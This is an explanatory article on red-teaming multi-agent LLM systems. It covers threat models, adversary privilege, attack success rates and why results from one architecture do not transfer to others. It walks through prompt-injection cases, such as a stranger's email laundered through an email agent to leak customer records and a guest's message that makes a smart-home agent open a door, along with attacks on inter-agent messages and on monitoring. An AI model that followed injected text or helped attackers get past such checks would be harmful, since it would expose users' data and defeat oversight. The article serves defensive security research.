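# Red-teaming multi-agent LLM systems: adversary privilege, varied architectures and the choice of a concrete scenario

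## What a multi-agent LLM system is and what red-teaming it involves

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. A multi-agent LLM system is a group of agents, each running on such a model, that work on a task together, pass messages to one another and operate software on a person's behalf. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It began in the military, spread to computer security and was applied to language models only a few years ago. Most of that recent work tested single models or chatbots. A multi-agent system gives an attacker more places to start, and such systems may differ widely from one another.

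### Agents, tools and memory

On its own, an LLM takes in text and returns text. It becomes an agent, by Anthropic's definition, when a developer places it in a loop with tools. A tool is software, such as a database search or a program that sends email, that the model can call by writing a request in a fixed format. The model first receives the task and a list of its tools, and it writes a request. Ordinary code carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another request or a final answer. Anything a tool returns therefore becomes part of the model's input, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. If an agent opens a web page, the page reaches the model in the same stream of text as the agent's instructions.

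An agent's short-term memory is its context window, the text that the model can take in at once. Many agents also have longer-term memory in files or databases that they write to during one task and read from in another. The difference matters for security because a misleading sentence in the context window normally disappears when the task ends, but if it is saved to a file, it can influence work that begins a week later.

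A system counts as multi-agent when it has two or more agents whose outputs affect one another through messages, shared memory or delegated tasks. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of such systems, uses a similar definition. It counts participants that can be addressed separately rather than models, so five agents running on one model form a multi-agent system, but one agent that queries its model five times and keeps the best answer does not.

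A small office assistant might have three agents. The orchestrator talks to the employee, splits up the work and combines the results. The database agent can search customer records but cannot send anything. The email agent can read the inbox and send messages but cannot open the database. An employee asks the assistant to remind every customer whose invoice is more than thirty days late. The orchestrator requests a list from the database agent, passes the names and amounts to the email agent, tells it to write to each customer, and reports to the employee when it has finished. Neither the database agent nor the email agent could have done this alone. The orchestrator directs the use of both the records and the mailbox, though it has no direct access to either.

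These agents exchange two kinds of information, which Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) call data and metadata in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*. The customer list is data, while a report from the email agent that one address bounced is metadata. The orchestrator uses such reports to track how the work is going and choose its next step.

### Ways of joining agents

The office assistant is arranged as a star, with the orchestrator at the centre and the specialists around it. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with this arrangement for most uses. Its weakness is that all information passes through the orchestrator. If the database agent finds information the email agent needs, the orchestrator has to recognise that and pass it on, and details tend to get lost after several such handoffs.

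In a chain, the database agent would pass its list directly to the email agent, which would see only what the database agent included. In a mesh, any agent can write to any other, so the email agent could message the database agent about the bounced address without involving the orchestrator. Larger systems sometimes use a message bus, where agents publish messages under topics and a router delivers each message to the agents that subscribe to its topic. Developers can then add agents without reconnecting the rest, but they find it harder to work out afterwards which message caused what.

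Agents that share memory don't need to message each other. The database agent would save the list of late payers in a common file, and the email agent would read it there. This setup has no coordinator whose failure would stop everything, but two agents may keep reacting to each other's notes indefinitely unless the developer sets a stopping rule. Production systems often mix these forms, for instance by using an orchestrator for the whole job and a shared store for one part of it.

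A system's topology, the pattern of connections between its agents, is only one part of its architecture. Two systems with a star topology can differ in which agent holds which permissions, how long memory lasts and who may add a new agent. According to Yang and colleagues, such features often change together when a developer alters a design, so it is hard to tell which one caused a difference in security.

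People accept these complications because several agents sometimes do better than one. Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)*, from January 2026, names three situations in which they consistently do: when irrelevant material would clutter a single agent's context, when parts of a task can run in parallel, and when one agent would have too many tools to choose well among them. Multi-agent systems typically use three to ten times as many tokens, the units of text for which model providers charge, but cheaper models can offset the expense. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, from July 2026, reports Anthropic's figures for a system in which a strong model plans and a cheaper one does the work. It achieved 96% of the strong model's performance on one browsing benchmark at 46% of the cost. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos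 5.2*, from November 2026, reports that one model coordinated more than 1,000 agents over eight days to build a prototype operating system. In October 2026, however, Anthropic advised developers that using fewer subagents can improve quality while reducing cost and delay.

### Red-teaming, benchmarks and accident studies

Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, trace red-teaming to American military simulations of the 1960s, in which a red team played the Soviet adversary and a blue team defended. Computer security and airport security later adopted the method. In AI the term has a looser sense, and NIST defines it as a structured testing effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. The term spread quickly. Less than a year after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022,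 the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recounts this history and argues that most of the effort has gone into finding technical flaws in models, and too little into examining the wider system. Microsoft's red team reached a similar view from practice. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) warns that an attack on a bare model may not work on the finished product, and that testing only the model will miss weaknesses in the software around it. In one operation, the team used injected prompts to discover the names of a product's internal functions, made the product write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. Testing the model alone could not have revealed that sequence. The same point applies even more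 strongly to multi-agent systems, because so much of such a system consists of the connections between models.

Unlike red-teaming, a capability benchmark sets every system the same tasks and scores the answers so that people can compare systems. Verma and colleagues compare evaluation to running existing software tests, and red-teaming to discovering bugs and writing new tests for them. A benchmark measures only what somebody has already defined, which Bullwinkel and colleagues regard as its main limit where new capabilities bring unfamiliar harms. Because red-teaming is open-ended, however, two skilled teams may attack the same product in quite different ways, and the number of flaws each finds depends as much on the team as on the product.

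An accident study starts from harm that has already happened and works back to the causes. Nobody can dismiss the failure as artificial, but the study covers only failures that occurred and that somebody noticed. A red team can produce a failure before it harms any customer, but this doesn't show how often the failure would arise in ordinary use. For the office assistant, a benchmark might consist of a hundred routine requests, an accident study might examine why a reminder went to the wrong customer, and a red team would try to make the assistant send customer records to a stranger. Red-teaming doesn't have to simulate malice, and Microsoft's team also plays the part of ordinary users who run into a failure by accident.

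### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is an attack that exploits the mixing of untrusted text with a developer's instructions to a model. NIST calls an injection direct when the attacker is the system's main user and types the text in, as when an employee tries to talk the office assistant out of its rules. It calls an injection indirect when the attacker instead controls something the system will read, such as a document or a web page. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described indirect injection early on, when most people assumed that whoever attacked a model would be the one prompting it. The victim of an indirect injection may be the user, who has asked for something harmless and doesn't know that a stranger's text is changing what the system does.

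Older software had a comparable problem called SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers learned to prevent it by sending commands and data to the database separately. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that no equivalent remedy exists for language models. A model treats its whole input as one sequence of text to continue, with no distinction between commands and data. Developers can make attacks harder by marking some passages as data or training the model to give them less weight, but neither method guarantees that the model won't follow instructions in those passages.

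David C recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase goes back to Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes, with some details changed, a mishap at the computing company Tymshare. Customers shared a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing file. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

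A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Hardy's compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the customer's, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given file. Its code was correct when written and became wrong only when the programmers gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose. Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The compiler would then write the debugging output using a token from the customer, so a customer without a token for the billing file could not damage that file.

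A multi-agent system has several deputies in a row. Suppose a stranger's email to the office contains a hidden instruction, and the email agent includes part of it in its report to the orchestrator, which treats the report as trusted. If the orchestrator then requests customer records from the database agent, the database agent receives what looks like a normal request. Triedman and colleagues describe this as laundering, because the adversary's request ends up looking like a trusted agent's output. They distinguish attacks on the metadata between agents from indirect prompt injection, a term they use for attacks on a single agent's reasoning. NIST defines indirect prompt injection by what the attacker controls, so its definition covers both. Readers who compare studies should check which definition each one uses.

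David C cites a design rule that a model handling text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. This is simple to state for a single agent, but in the office assistant the rule would have to keep applying to the stranger's words as they passed through the email agent's report to the orchestrator, even after two models had paraphrased them.

### Threat models and two basic measurements

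Before testing, a red team needs a threat model, which states who attacks, what they know and control, what they want and what must be protected. NIST divides attackers' aims into disrupting a service, corrupting its results, extracting private information and getting around restrictions on use. Attackers' knowledge ranges from almost nothing to full access to a model's internals. Yang and colleagues add how long the attacker's influence lasts and whether it begins with an outsider, a user, a participating agent or somebody who controls shared infrastructure. For the office assistant, a threat model might describe an outsider who can send one email, has never seen the agents' instructions and wants the customer records, which the company must keep private. If the same person also had an employee's login, the red team would need a different test.

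Studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet the study's condition for success. Suppose a tester plants a hidden instruction in an email, asks the assistant to summarise the inbox and repeats this ten times. In three runs a customer record goes to an outside address, so the rate is 3/10, or 30%. In two other runs the database agent retrieves the record but no agent sends it. A study that counts retrieval as success would report 5/10, or 50%. If the ten runs used five different emails twice each, and the three leaks came from three different emails, a study that counts emails that worked at least once would report 3/5, or 60%, for the same ten runs.

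Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that discrepancies of this kind are common in published work on jailbreaking, the use of prompts to get around a model's restrictions. They argue that two rates are comparable only if they estimate quantities that can meaningfully be compared and each study measured its own quantity properly. More runs reduce random error but do not make mismatched rates comparable. Ten runs are few, since three successes in ten give a standard 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%.

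Benign task success is the share of ordinary tasks that the system completes correctly with no attacker present. If the assistant correctly handles eight of ten routine requests, it scores 80%. This figure should appear alongside the attack success rate because a defence can easily improve one while worsening the other. A filter that blocks every outgoing message containing customer data might cut leaks from three in ten to none, but it would also stop the payment reminders, and benign task success might drop to 40%. Even without a defence, a low attack success rate can simply mean that the system is not very capable. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a small model that cannot read instructions in an encoded form and so never follows them. Similarly, an email agent that fails to send half of its messages will leak less.

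## How studies specify the adversary and its privilege

An attack success rate applies only to the kind of attacker tested. A leak in 30% of runs is alarming if the attacker is a stranger who can send the office an email, but unremarkable if the attacker administers the company's servers. Studies describe their attackers in different terms and at very different levels of detail. The word "privilege" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings.

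### User privilege and adversary privilege

User privilege means the permissions of the account the system acts for. Adversary privilege means the access and control that a threat model grants the attacker. In ordinary software the two tend to increase together, since an intruder who steals an administrator's password also gets the administrator's permissions. In an agent system, an attacker can have a lot of one and very little of the other.

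*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a smart home whose agent serves an owner and a guest. The guest has low user privilege because only the owner may tell the agent to open the front door. As an adversary, however, the guest knows the system's whole architecture and its list of tools, and lacks only the ability to change the model or interfere with the agents as they run. The guest leaves a message containing an instruction. When the owner asks the agent to read out the guest's messages, the agent is acting for the owner and so has permission to open the door. The researchers simulated this by attaching the guest's instruction directly to the owner's request, and the attack remained feasible against SecAlign, a defence that trains the model to resist injected instructions. Attaching the text directly probably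 makes the attack easier than requiring the agent to fetch the message with a tool.

In the opposite case, a technician maintains the office assistant's message router but has no account on the assistant. The technician has no user privilege but could still rewrite every message between the agents.

Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation by what the user asked for, regardless of what the account permits. For a request q, let T(q) be the smallest set of actions that would fulfil it. Any action outside T(q) is an escalation, whether a tool call or a message to another agent. If an employee asks the office assistant to send payment reminders and the database agent also passes on each customer's order history, this is an escalation, even if the employee is entitled to see order histories and nothing has left the company. The definition is strict and covers many kinds of attack, but testers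 have to write out T(q) for every task, and they may disagree about, for example, whether a reminder needs the customer's telephone number.

### Four starting positions

Yang and colleagues sort attackers by where their influence begins. An external adversary controls content or services outside the system, such as an email that the office assistant will read. A user-level adversary works through an authorised interface, like an employee who types requests. A member adversary controls one or more of the agents, for example, if the company installed an email agent from a dishonest supplier. An infrastructure adversary controls something the agents share, such as the coordinator, the memory store, the router or the software that monitors for attacks.

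Some attackers are hard to classify in this scheme. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2025) distinguishes interception of messages from attacks on the agents themselves and from attackers who are already inside. When somebody rewrites messages in transit, the agents at both ends remain honest, so a count of compromised agents would be zero. Such an attacker usually belongs under infrastructure. But if the email agent in the middle of a chain alters the messages it passes along, the same tampering comes from a member. The orchestrator is also hard to classify because it is both an agent and the coordinator that the other agents depend on.

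Position is also a weak indicator of how much an attacker can do. An attacker who controls the email agent can lie to the orchestrator about the inbox, while one who controls the orchestrator can direct every agent in the office. Yang and colleagues therefore treat position as only one entry in a threat model.

### The remaining fields of a threat model

Studies reduce the attacker's knowledge to a label more often than any other part of the adversary's specification. *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses three labels. A black-box attacker knows no more than a regular user, a white-box attacker has access to everything, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. Grey-box attackers can differ greatly. One might guess the pattern of communication from what the system does, since a system that imitates a software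 company probably has a manager, a designer and an engineer. Another might know exactly which model one agent runs on and what it reads, but nothing about the other agents. A study that reports only "grey-box" omits which part of the system the attacker knew.

The threat model must also list what the attacker can alter. In He and colleagues' scheme, the attacker could alter the initial request, an agent's model, its instructions, its tools, the messages, or the system's environment. Reading, delaying, deleting and rewriting messages are separate powers, and a router might let an attacker read and delay messages but not delete or rewrite them. If the attacker controls agents, their number and ability to coordinate also matter.

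*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts attacks into four classes by persistence. An attack can take effect within one call to the model, within one session, or across sessions through something the agent wrote to memory. The fourth and slowest class covers payloads in a model's weights or training data, and harms that have no single payload. Chu coded 116 papers and found no benchmark that tested either of the two slowest classes. A single coder made these assignments, so the exact counts are uncertain, but coding error is less likely to explain a complete absence.

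The query budget, the number of attempts the attacker gets, is easy to leave out of a paper. An attack that works only 3% of the time has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty independent attempts (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). It also matters whether the attacker sees the result of each attempt, because only then can they use it to improve the next one.

Finally, the threat model must specify what has to be protected and for whom. If the adversary aims to extract private information, the threat model must also define where disclosure counts as a leak. For example, AgentLeak, a benchmark that measures leakage through the channels between agents, can detect failures that a check of the final answer would miss.

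The table fills in these fields for four possible attackers on the office assistant. The values are illustrative.

| Field | External | User-level | Member | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Stranger with no account | Junior employee with a login | Supplier of the email agent | Technician who runs the message router |
| Knowledge | That the office uses an assistant | Own conversations, and the agents' roles as guessed from them | The email agent's model and instructions | Topology and the text of every message |
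| Can alter | Text of emails to the office | Own requests | The email agent's instructions and reports | Order, delivery and content of messages |
| Agents held | None | None | One of three | None |
| Persistence | One task | One session | Until the company replaces the agent | One week of access |
| Query budget | Ten emails, no results seen | Fifty requests, all answers seen | Twenty tasks, own agent's view only | Twenty tasks, all messages seen |
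| Protected property | Customer records stay inside the company | Customers of other branches stay hidden from this employee | The supplier learns no more than the reminders require | Customers receive reminders with the correct amounts |

The protected property differs from column to column because an adversary's access can make some tests uninformative. The technician's position includes reading every message, so there is no point in testing whether the customer list stays secret from the technician. It is still worth testing whether the technician can change an amount without anybody noticing.

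### What a result for one attacker implies about another

If a stronger attacker can do everything a weaker one can, and perhaps more, its best attack must succeed at least as often against the same system under the same definition of success. This is because every attack open to the weaker attacker is also open to the stronger one. For example, if a stranger can extract customer records in 30% of runs with an email, an attacker who can send the same email and also controls the database agent can do so in at least 30%.

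A defence that withstood every attack open to the stronger attacker would also withstand the weaker one. But a filter on incoming email might reduce the stranger's best success rate to zero without showing how well it would hold against an attacker who also controls the database agent, because that attacker has routes that bypass the filter. Similarly, if an attack depends on the stronger attacker's extra powers, its success doesn't show whether an attacker with fewer powers could achieve the same result.

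This reasoning concerns the best possible attacks, but experiments measure only the attacks someone thought of. A study can give its attacker control of an entire agent, run a clumsy script on it, and record a lower success rate than another study gets from a well-written email. The lower rate means that the study sampled A(S) badly, not that the stronger attacker is less dangerous.

Ji and colleagues also built a defence called SEAgent, which attaches fixed security labels to every agent, tool and database and blocks actions that break a policy. SEAgent reduced the success rate to 0% for every attack they ran from existing benchmarks. Their threat model assumes that tools are trustworthy and that the adversary cannot interfere with the running system, so the result doesn't apply to an infrastructure attacker who can edit the labels. The benchmark attacks are also only a sample of what the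 attackers it does cover might try. *Persuasion from Within* (2026) likewise tests only part of what its attacker could do. Its insider, an agent that learns to sway a group's debate, trains on an undefended system and then faces the defended ones without retraining. An insider who could retrain against each defence could use the same attacks and others, so the success rates against those defences are a minimum for an attacker in that position.

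The argument does not apply across all four positions, from external to infrastructure, because they do not form a single ranking. If customers can update their details on the company's website, an outsider who fills in the form puts text into a record that the database agent will later read. A dishonest email agent cannot do this, since it has no access to the database and must go through the orchestrator, but it can forge reports, which the outsider cannot. A result for one of these attackers therefore implies nothing about the other. The same problem arises with an infrastructure attacker who controls only the telemetry service, since this person can hide an attack from the company but may be unable to start one.

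A study can restore the order by granting powers cumulatively. Anyone on the internet can fill in the form, so it would be reasonable to assume that the supplier of the email agent can too. But the threat model has to include this assumption, and the experiment has to let that attacker use both routes.

### An attacker who controls the network

In the Dolev–Yao model, published in 1983 by Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, the attacker controls the network and can intercept, change, replay and invent messages. The attacker's only limit is that it cannot read an encrypted message or forge a signature without the key. If a protocol's secrets are safe from this attacker, they are also safe from every weaker attacker on the network, and programs such as ProVerif and Tamarin can check whether they are. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) assumes an attacker of this kind for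 agents, one who can intercept traffic, replay access tokens and falsify metadata but cannot fully compromise the language model.

Such a proof is worth less when agents communicate in free-form language. Even if the agents in the office signed their messages, a stranger could pass a request through the email agent, whose report would reach the orchestrator with a valid signature. The attack would succeed without anyone forging or altering a message, so the classical guarantee would still hold. A signature shows who wrote a message and that it arrived unchanged, but not whether someone manipulated the writer into sending it.

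*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between tampering with a protocol and tampering with meaning. It adds that in many agent systems, messages typically lack even the older protection of cryptographic authentication. The agents instead recognise one another by role descriptions and the course of the conversation, which an attacker can imitate.

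Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, extend the Dolev–Yao attacker with the power to place instructions in a tool's output, to exaggerate an agent's or tool's stated capabilities and permissions, and to exploit delegation so that an agent passes on more authority than it received. They checked five agent protocols against eleven security principles and found 33 violations in the specifications, plus another 20 when they modelled protocols in combination. In one of these combinations, a bridge connects the Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which agents call tools, to A2A, through which agents delegate to each other. An instruction injected through MCP enlarges a delegation in A2A, a violation that an analyst who studied either protocol alone would miss.

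The count of 33 violations needs some care, because Zheng and Zhang wrote the eleven principles themselves. Some violations break a protocol's own stated requirements. For example, MCP's specification requires servers to sanitise tool output, but the reference software does not do this. Others concern matters that a specification doesn't cover, and Zheng and Zhang label these separately as design gaps. Formal methods can firmly guarantee limits on an agent's permissions, but not on how the meaning of a text affects it. Ordinary code can exactly enforce the rule that an agent may delegate only capabilities it holds, by comparing two lists. The rule that outside text must not change an agent's instructions is just as easy to write in logic, but whether a given sentence has changed a model's behaviour is a matter of probability.

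### Traitors among the members

In the Byzantine model, the attacker is inside the group rather than on the network. Some members are traitors who may behave in any way, including telling different things to different members, and the loyal members must still reach the same decision. Pease, Shostak and Lamport introduced this problem in 1980 and named it in 1982. If members cannot sign their messages, the problem is solvable only when fewer than a third of them are traitors, so a group of seven can tolerate two traitors but not three.

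The reason is easiest to see with three members, one of them a traitor. Anna sends her vote to Ben and Clara, who then compare what they received. Anna told Clara "yes", but Ben says Anna told him "no". Either Anna told them different things or Ben is lying, and Clara sees the same evidence in both cases, so no rule can always lead her to the right answer. Seven members with three traitors have the same problem, because the seven can form three blocs of at most three members, any one of which could consist entirely of traitors. Signatures would let Ben prove what Anna sent him, so a study that uses the bound should state whether its agents can sign messages. A group beyond the bound loses its guarantee, but attacks on it can still fail.

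The proof assumes that loyal members follow the procedure exactly. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language-model agents do. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents had up to fifty rounds to agree on one of their starting numbers, and no agent had a reason to prefer any of them. With no traitors, ordinary code could solve this in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number. The language-model agents reached valid agreement in only 41.6% of 600 runs. The rate was 67.4% for the larger of the two models and 15.8% for the smaller. Merely mentioning in the instructions that traitors might exist cut the larger model's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

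Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four traitors to eight honest agents. These traitors were weak by classical standards, because they could not tell different members different things, forge an identity or suppress a message. Agreement still became rarer, mostly because the groups ran out of time, and the traitors seldom steered them to a wrong number. The two models tested came from one family and had 8 and 14 billion parameters. The larger one did better, which suggests that stronger models would do better still. The proof's assumption would still fail for any honest agent that only usually follows the procedure, because such an agent is not a loyal member in the proof's sense.

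*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) seems to report the opposite. Its groups of seven agents often reached correct answers with six "malicious" members, far beyond the classical limit. But these members were agents running on a weaker model, and the researchers picked ten questions per task that strong models tend to answer correctly and weak ones do not. A weak model that makes honest mistakes is a much milder opponent than an adversary that plans its lies, and the classical limit does not rule out withstanding mild opponents. The results also varied with the task. On mathematics, a fully connected group was right in 90% of rounds, whereas on a test of whether to answer or refuse a request, a star-shaped group with a malicious agent at its centre was right in 10%.

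The two groups also disagree about how credulous agents are. Zheng and colleagues say language-model agents have a healthy scepticism towards wrong messages, while He and colleagues see a lack of scepticism as a basic weakness, since most frameworks let agents act on what they receive without checking it. Both may be right about their own cases, because an agent can redo a sum that another agent got wrong but has no comparable way to check a report that the manager has approved a transfer.

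The bound f < n/3 is also useful only if f stays small and the group's membership is stable, and both assumptions are doubtful in practice. The bound covers any set of f traitors, but one sentence may compromise every agent that runs on the same model, which could raise f from zero to seven at once in a group of seven. Yang and colleagues point out that some systems let agents create new agents during a task. If two traitors in a group of seven each create another, four of the nine agents are traitors, and a group that began within the limit is now well outside it.

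### What practitioner guides ask for

A company's security team is more likely to use an industry guide than distributed-systems theory. Most of these guides are organised by threat or system component, and readers often have to infer the attacker.

The *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), from the software security nonprofit OWASP, applies OWASP's earlier catalogue of agent threats to systems with several agents. It uses MAESTRO, the Cloud Security Alliance's method for finding weaknesses in each layer of an agent's architecture and in how the layers interact. *Quickstart*, a short set of instructions for MAESTRO, takes a team through business context, layers, trust boundaries, top threats and mitigations in thirty minutes, with no separate step for describing the attacker.

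The OWASP guide's worked examples, summarised in *10 - Case Studies*, show the consequences. One concerns an agent that handles expense claims. A user-level attacker could word a claim so that the system retrieves a lenient policy. The same list includes the agent approving a receipt once and flagging it the next time, which requires no attacker. Another example involves a fake tool server, which Yang and colleagues would class as an external position. All of these problems are worth fixing, but a red team could not run them as one test or combine them into one success rate.

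In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) propose seventeen additional classes of threat, of which they judge ten absent from the guide and seven partly covered. Some are clearly attacks that need several agents, such as splitting a forbidden task into pieces that each look harmless alone and giving each piece to a different agent. Others are accidents, such as a goal gradually changing as agents pass it down a chain. The additions make the guide's catalogue more complete, but it still mixes attacks with accidents.

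The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) is closer to a test manual. According to *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, an independent summary, it has twelve categories of test, including one for orchestration and multi-agent exploitation. In that category, testers abuse trust between agents or corrupt the orchestrator's state through the replies of the agents it manages. The guide explicitly leaves threat modelling to MAESTRO. A team that follows both documents will know which layers to examine and which procedures to run, but must still decide how much its hypothetical attacker knows and controls.

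*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes ATLAS, a knowledge base from the American nonprofit research organisation MITRE, which catalogues the tactics and techniques that adversaries use against AI systems. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly and recently added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE (2026) also used it to analyse OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and identify chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on and that a defender might therefore block first. ATLAS can supply a realistic sequence of moves, but a red team still has to specify the adversary's budget and persistence, and the property to be protected in its own system.

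*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored sixteen such frameworks against 193 threats on a three-point scale. OWASP's agentic security work came first with 65.3% coverage, yet no framework reached majority coverage of any single category. Both results can be true if the lowest score is one point and the percentage is the average score divided by three. A framework that ignored every threat would then get 33%, and 65.3% would correspond to an average of 1.96, just under the paper's minimum of 2 for majority coverage. On a scale that starts at zero, OWASP's work would have about 48%. On that scale, the frameworks together would cover about 12% of the category for non-determinism, where a system behaves differently on identical inputs, and 17% of data leakage.

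These figures and the ranking of the frameworks also depend on the list of threats. A generative model generated about 1,700 candidates from a description of multi-agent systems, and a certified professional reviewed them. Many of the threats kept after review concern approval screens that hide what the agents are about to do. The study is decent evidence that the frameworks leave large gaps, but weak evidence about which framework is best. Even a framework that covered every threat would not provide a test. *Every Component Passed Review*, a presentation for the security conference TROOPERS, calls OWASP's list of ten agent threats "a checklist with no map" unless testers also identify where in the system an attack starts and how it moves.

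### How strong an attacker to assume

The best argument for assuming a strong attacker is that defences that work against one also work against weaker attackers. Secrecy about a system's design is also unreliable protection, and cryptographers since the nineteenth century have assumed that the enemy knows everything but the key. Yang and colleagues cite attacks that extract a multi-agent system's prompts, tools and architecture, and others that infer its topology, so an attacker who starts with black-box knowledge may learn more about the system.

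However, a strong attacker can make an attack study nearly meaningless. If the attacker controls the database agent and the goal is to read customer records, success shows only that the database agent can read customer records. He et al. observe that malicious requests from ordinary users are among the most common attacks by individuals in practice. A white-box insider's success does not show whether those requests would work. Defences can also make a system less useful. In tests by Ji et al., IsolateGPT, which isolates each tool behind its own model, lowered task success by up to 34%. A company may reasonably refuse to accept that loss to stop an attacker it will never face.

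Records of real attacks can help researchers decide which attackers are realistic, up to a point. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), each technique now carries a maturity grade based on the evidence for its use, and "feasible" means it has worked in a research setting. A "feasible" technique may be impractical for criminals, or they may have used it without anyone noticing, because evidence lags behind events.

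White-box access does not guarantee a strong test either. He and colleagues note that the most powerful attacks on single models use gradients, which measure how small changes to the input alter the output, and that computing gradients across a whole multi-agent system is currently infeasible. A researcher with complete knowledge of the system may therefore still be searching by trial and error, and a low success rate may reflect a weak search rather than a robust system.

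Much of the disagreement disappears once researchers state what they want to prove. To show that a system is vulnerable, they should use the weakest attacker that succeeds, because the finding then applies to everyone with at least those powers. For the office assistant, a team could start with the stranger's ten emails, then reveal the agents' roles, then provide an employee's login, and report the first step at which records leak. To show that a defence works, the team should start with the strongest attacker who does not already have what the defence is meant to protect, let that attacker adapt, and remove powers only for documented reasons.

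## Why results from one architecture do not carry over to others

Suppose a red team tests a company's office assistant against one attacker, a malicious employee, and finds that it completes 10% of the employee's harmful requests. The company has little reason to assume the same rate at another branch, where agents pass work along a chain. Even a handful of agents allows a huge number of designs, and testing each agent alone does not show how they behave together. A change of design can also raise the rate on one kind of task and lower it on another, so a general rate for "multi-agent systems" would depend on which systems it included.

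### Eight dimensions and a million graphs

Yang and colleagues describe an architecture along eight dimensions. Each is a decision that the developer of the office assistant could have made differently.

| Dimension | What it covers | An example from the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Communication topology | Which agents can message each other directly | Whether the database agent can write to the email agent |
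| Protocol semantics | How agents exchange information, and whether its origin and purpose survive the exchange | Whether a report marks which sentences came from a stranger's email |
| Composition | Which agents take part, in what roles, and how independent they are | Whether all three agents run on the same model |
| Coordination mechanism | How separate contributions become one decision | Whether the orchestrator decides alone or the agents vote |
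| State architecture | Where information stays, who can reach it and for how long | Whether the list of late payers remains in a shared file |
| Membership and trust | Who may join, and whom the others trust | Whether the orchestrator may create a second email agent |
| Authority placement | Which agents hold or can pass on permissions | Whether the email agent may send without approval |
| Oversight architecture | Who can observe the work, and how much of it | Whether a monitor sees every message or only outgoing email |

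Changing any of these dimensions can alter how far an attack reaches, how long it lasts or how much damage it does. Yang and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which dimensions differ between the systems they compare, and to vary one at a time where they can.

Topology alone allows more systems than anyone could test. Each of n named agents could send messages to each of the other n − 1, so there are n(n − 1) possible one-way channels. A design either includes or omits each channel, which gives 2^(n(n−1)) directed message graphs. That is 2⁶ = 64 for three agents, 2¹² = 4,096 for four and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 for five. The office assistant's star is one of the 64 and uses four of the six possible channels.

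Leaving out every graph that cuts an agent off from the rest, such as the one with no channels, only reduces the 64 to 54. The database agent and the email agent can't be swapped. If all the agents were interchangeable, only 16 of the 64 graphs would be distinct. With just two settings for each of the other seven dimensions, three agents allow 64 × 2⁷ = 8,192 designs.

*MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on the channels between agents, used about 8,100 GPU hours for 240,000 runs of systems with five to seven agents. At that rate, running 100 tasks once on every possible five-agent graph would take about 3.5 million GPU hours.

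The large number of possible architectures does not by itself prevent generalisation. Engineers do not need to test every possible bridge, because they know how a bridge's strength depends on its parts. A red team could test a few systems and predict the safety of the others if the safety of a system's parts determined the safety of the whole, or if each design choice had about the same effect in every system.

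### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

In the office assistant, the database agent reads records and the email agent sends messages. Neither could leak a record to a stranger alone, but together they could. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (March 2026) proves that when a forbidden capability requires two others at once, two agents may be able to reach it together even if neither can alone. It also shows that the smallest example needs only three capabilities, which here would be reading, sending and leaking. A map of one-to-one links between capabilities would miss the danger, because neither reading nor sending leads to a leak by itself.

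A second proof, in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026), shows that safety can depend on which agents interact. The paper defines a system as unsafe if any agent in it ever requests a program from a dangerous set. It constructs two families of agents, α₁, α₂, … and β₁, β₂, …, each safe alone on every input. A pair αᵢ and βⱼ is unsafe exactly when i = j. Finding that α₁ is safe alone and with β₂ therefore does not show that it is safe with β₁.

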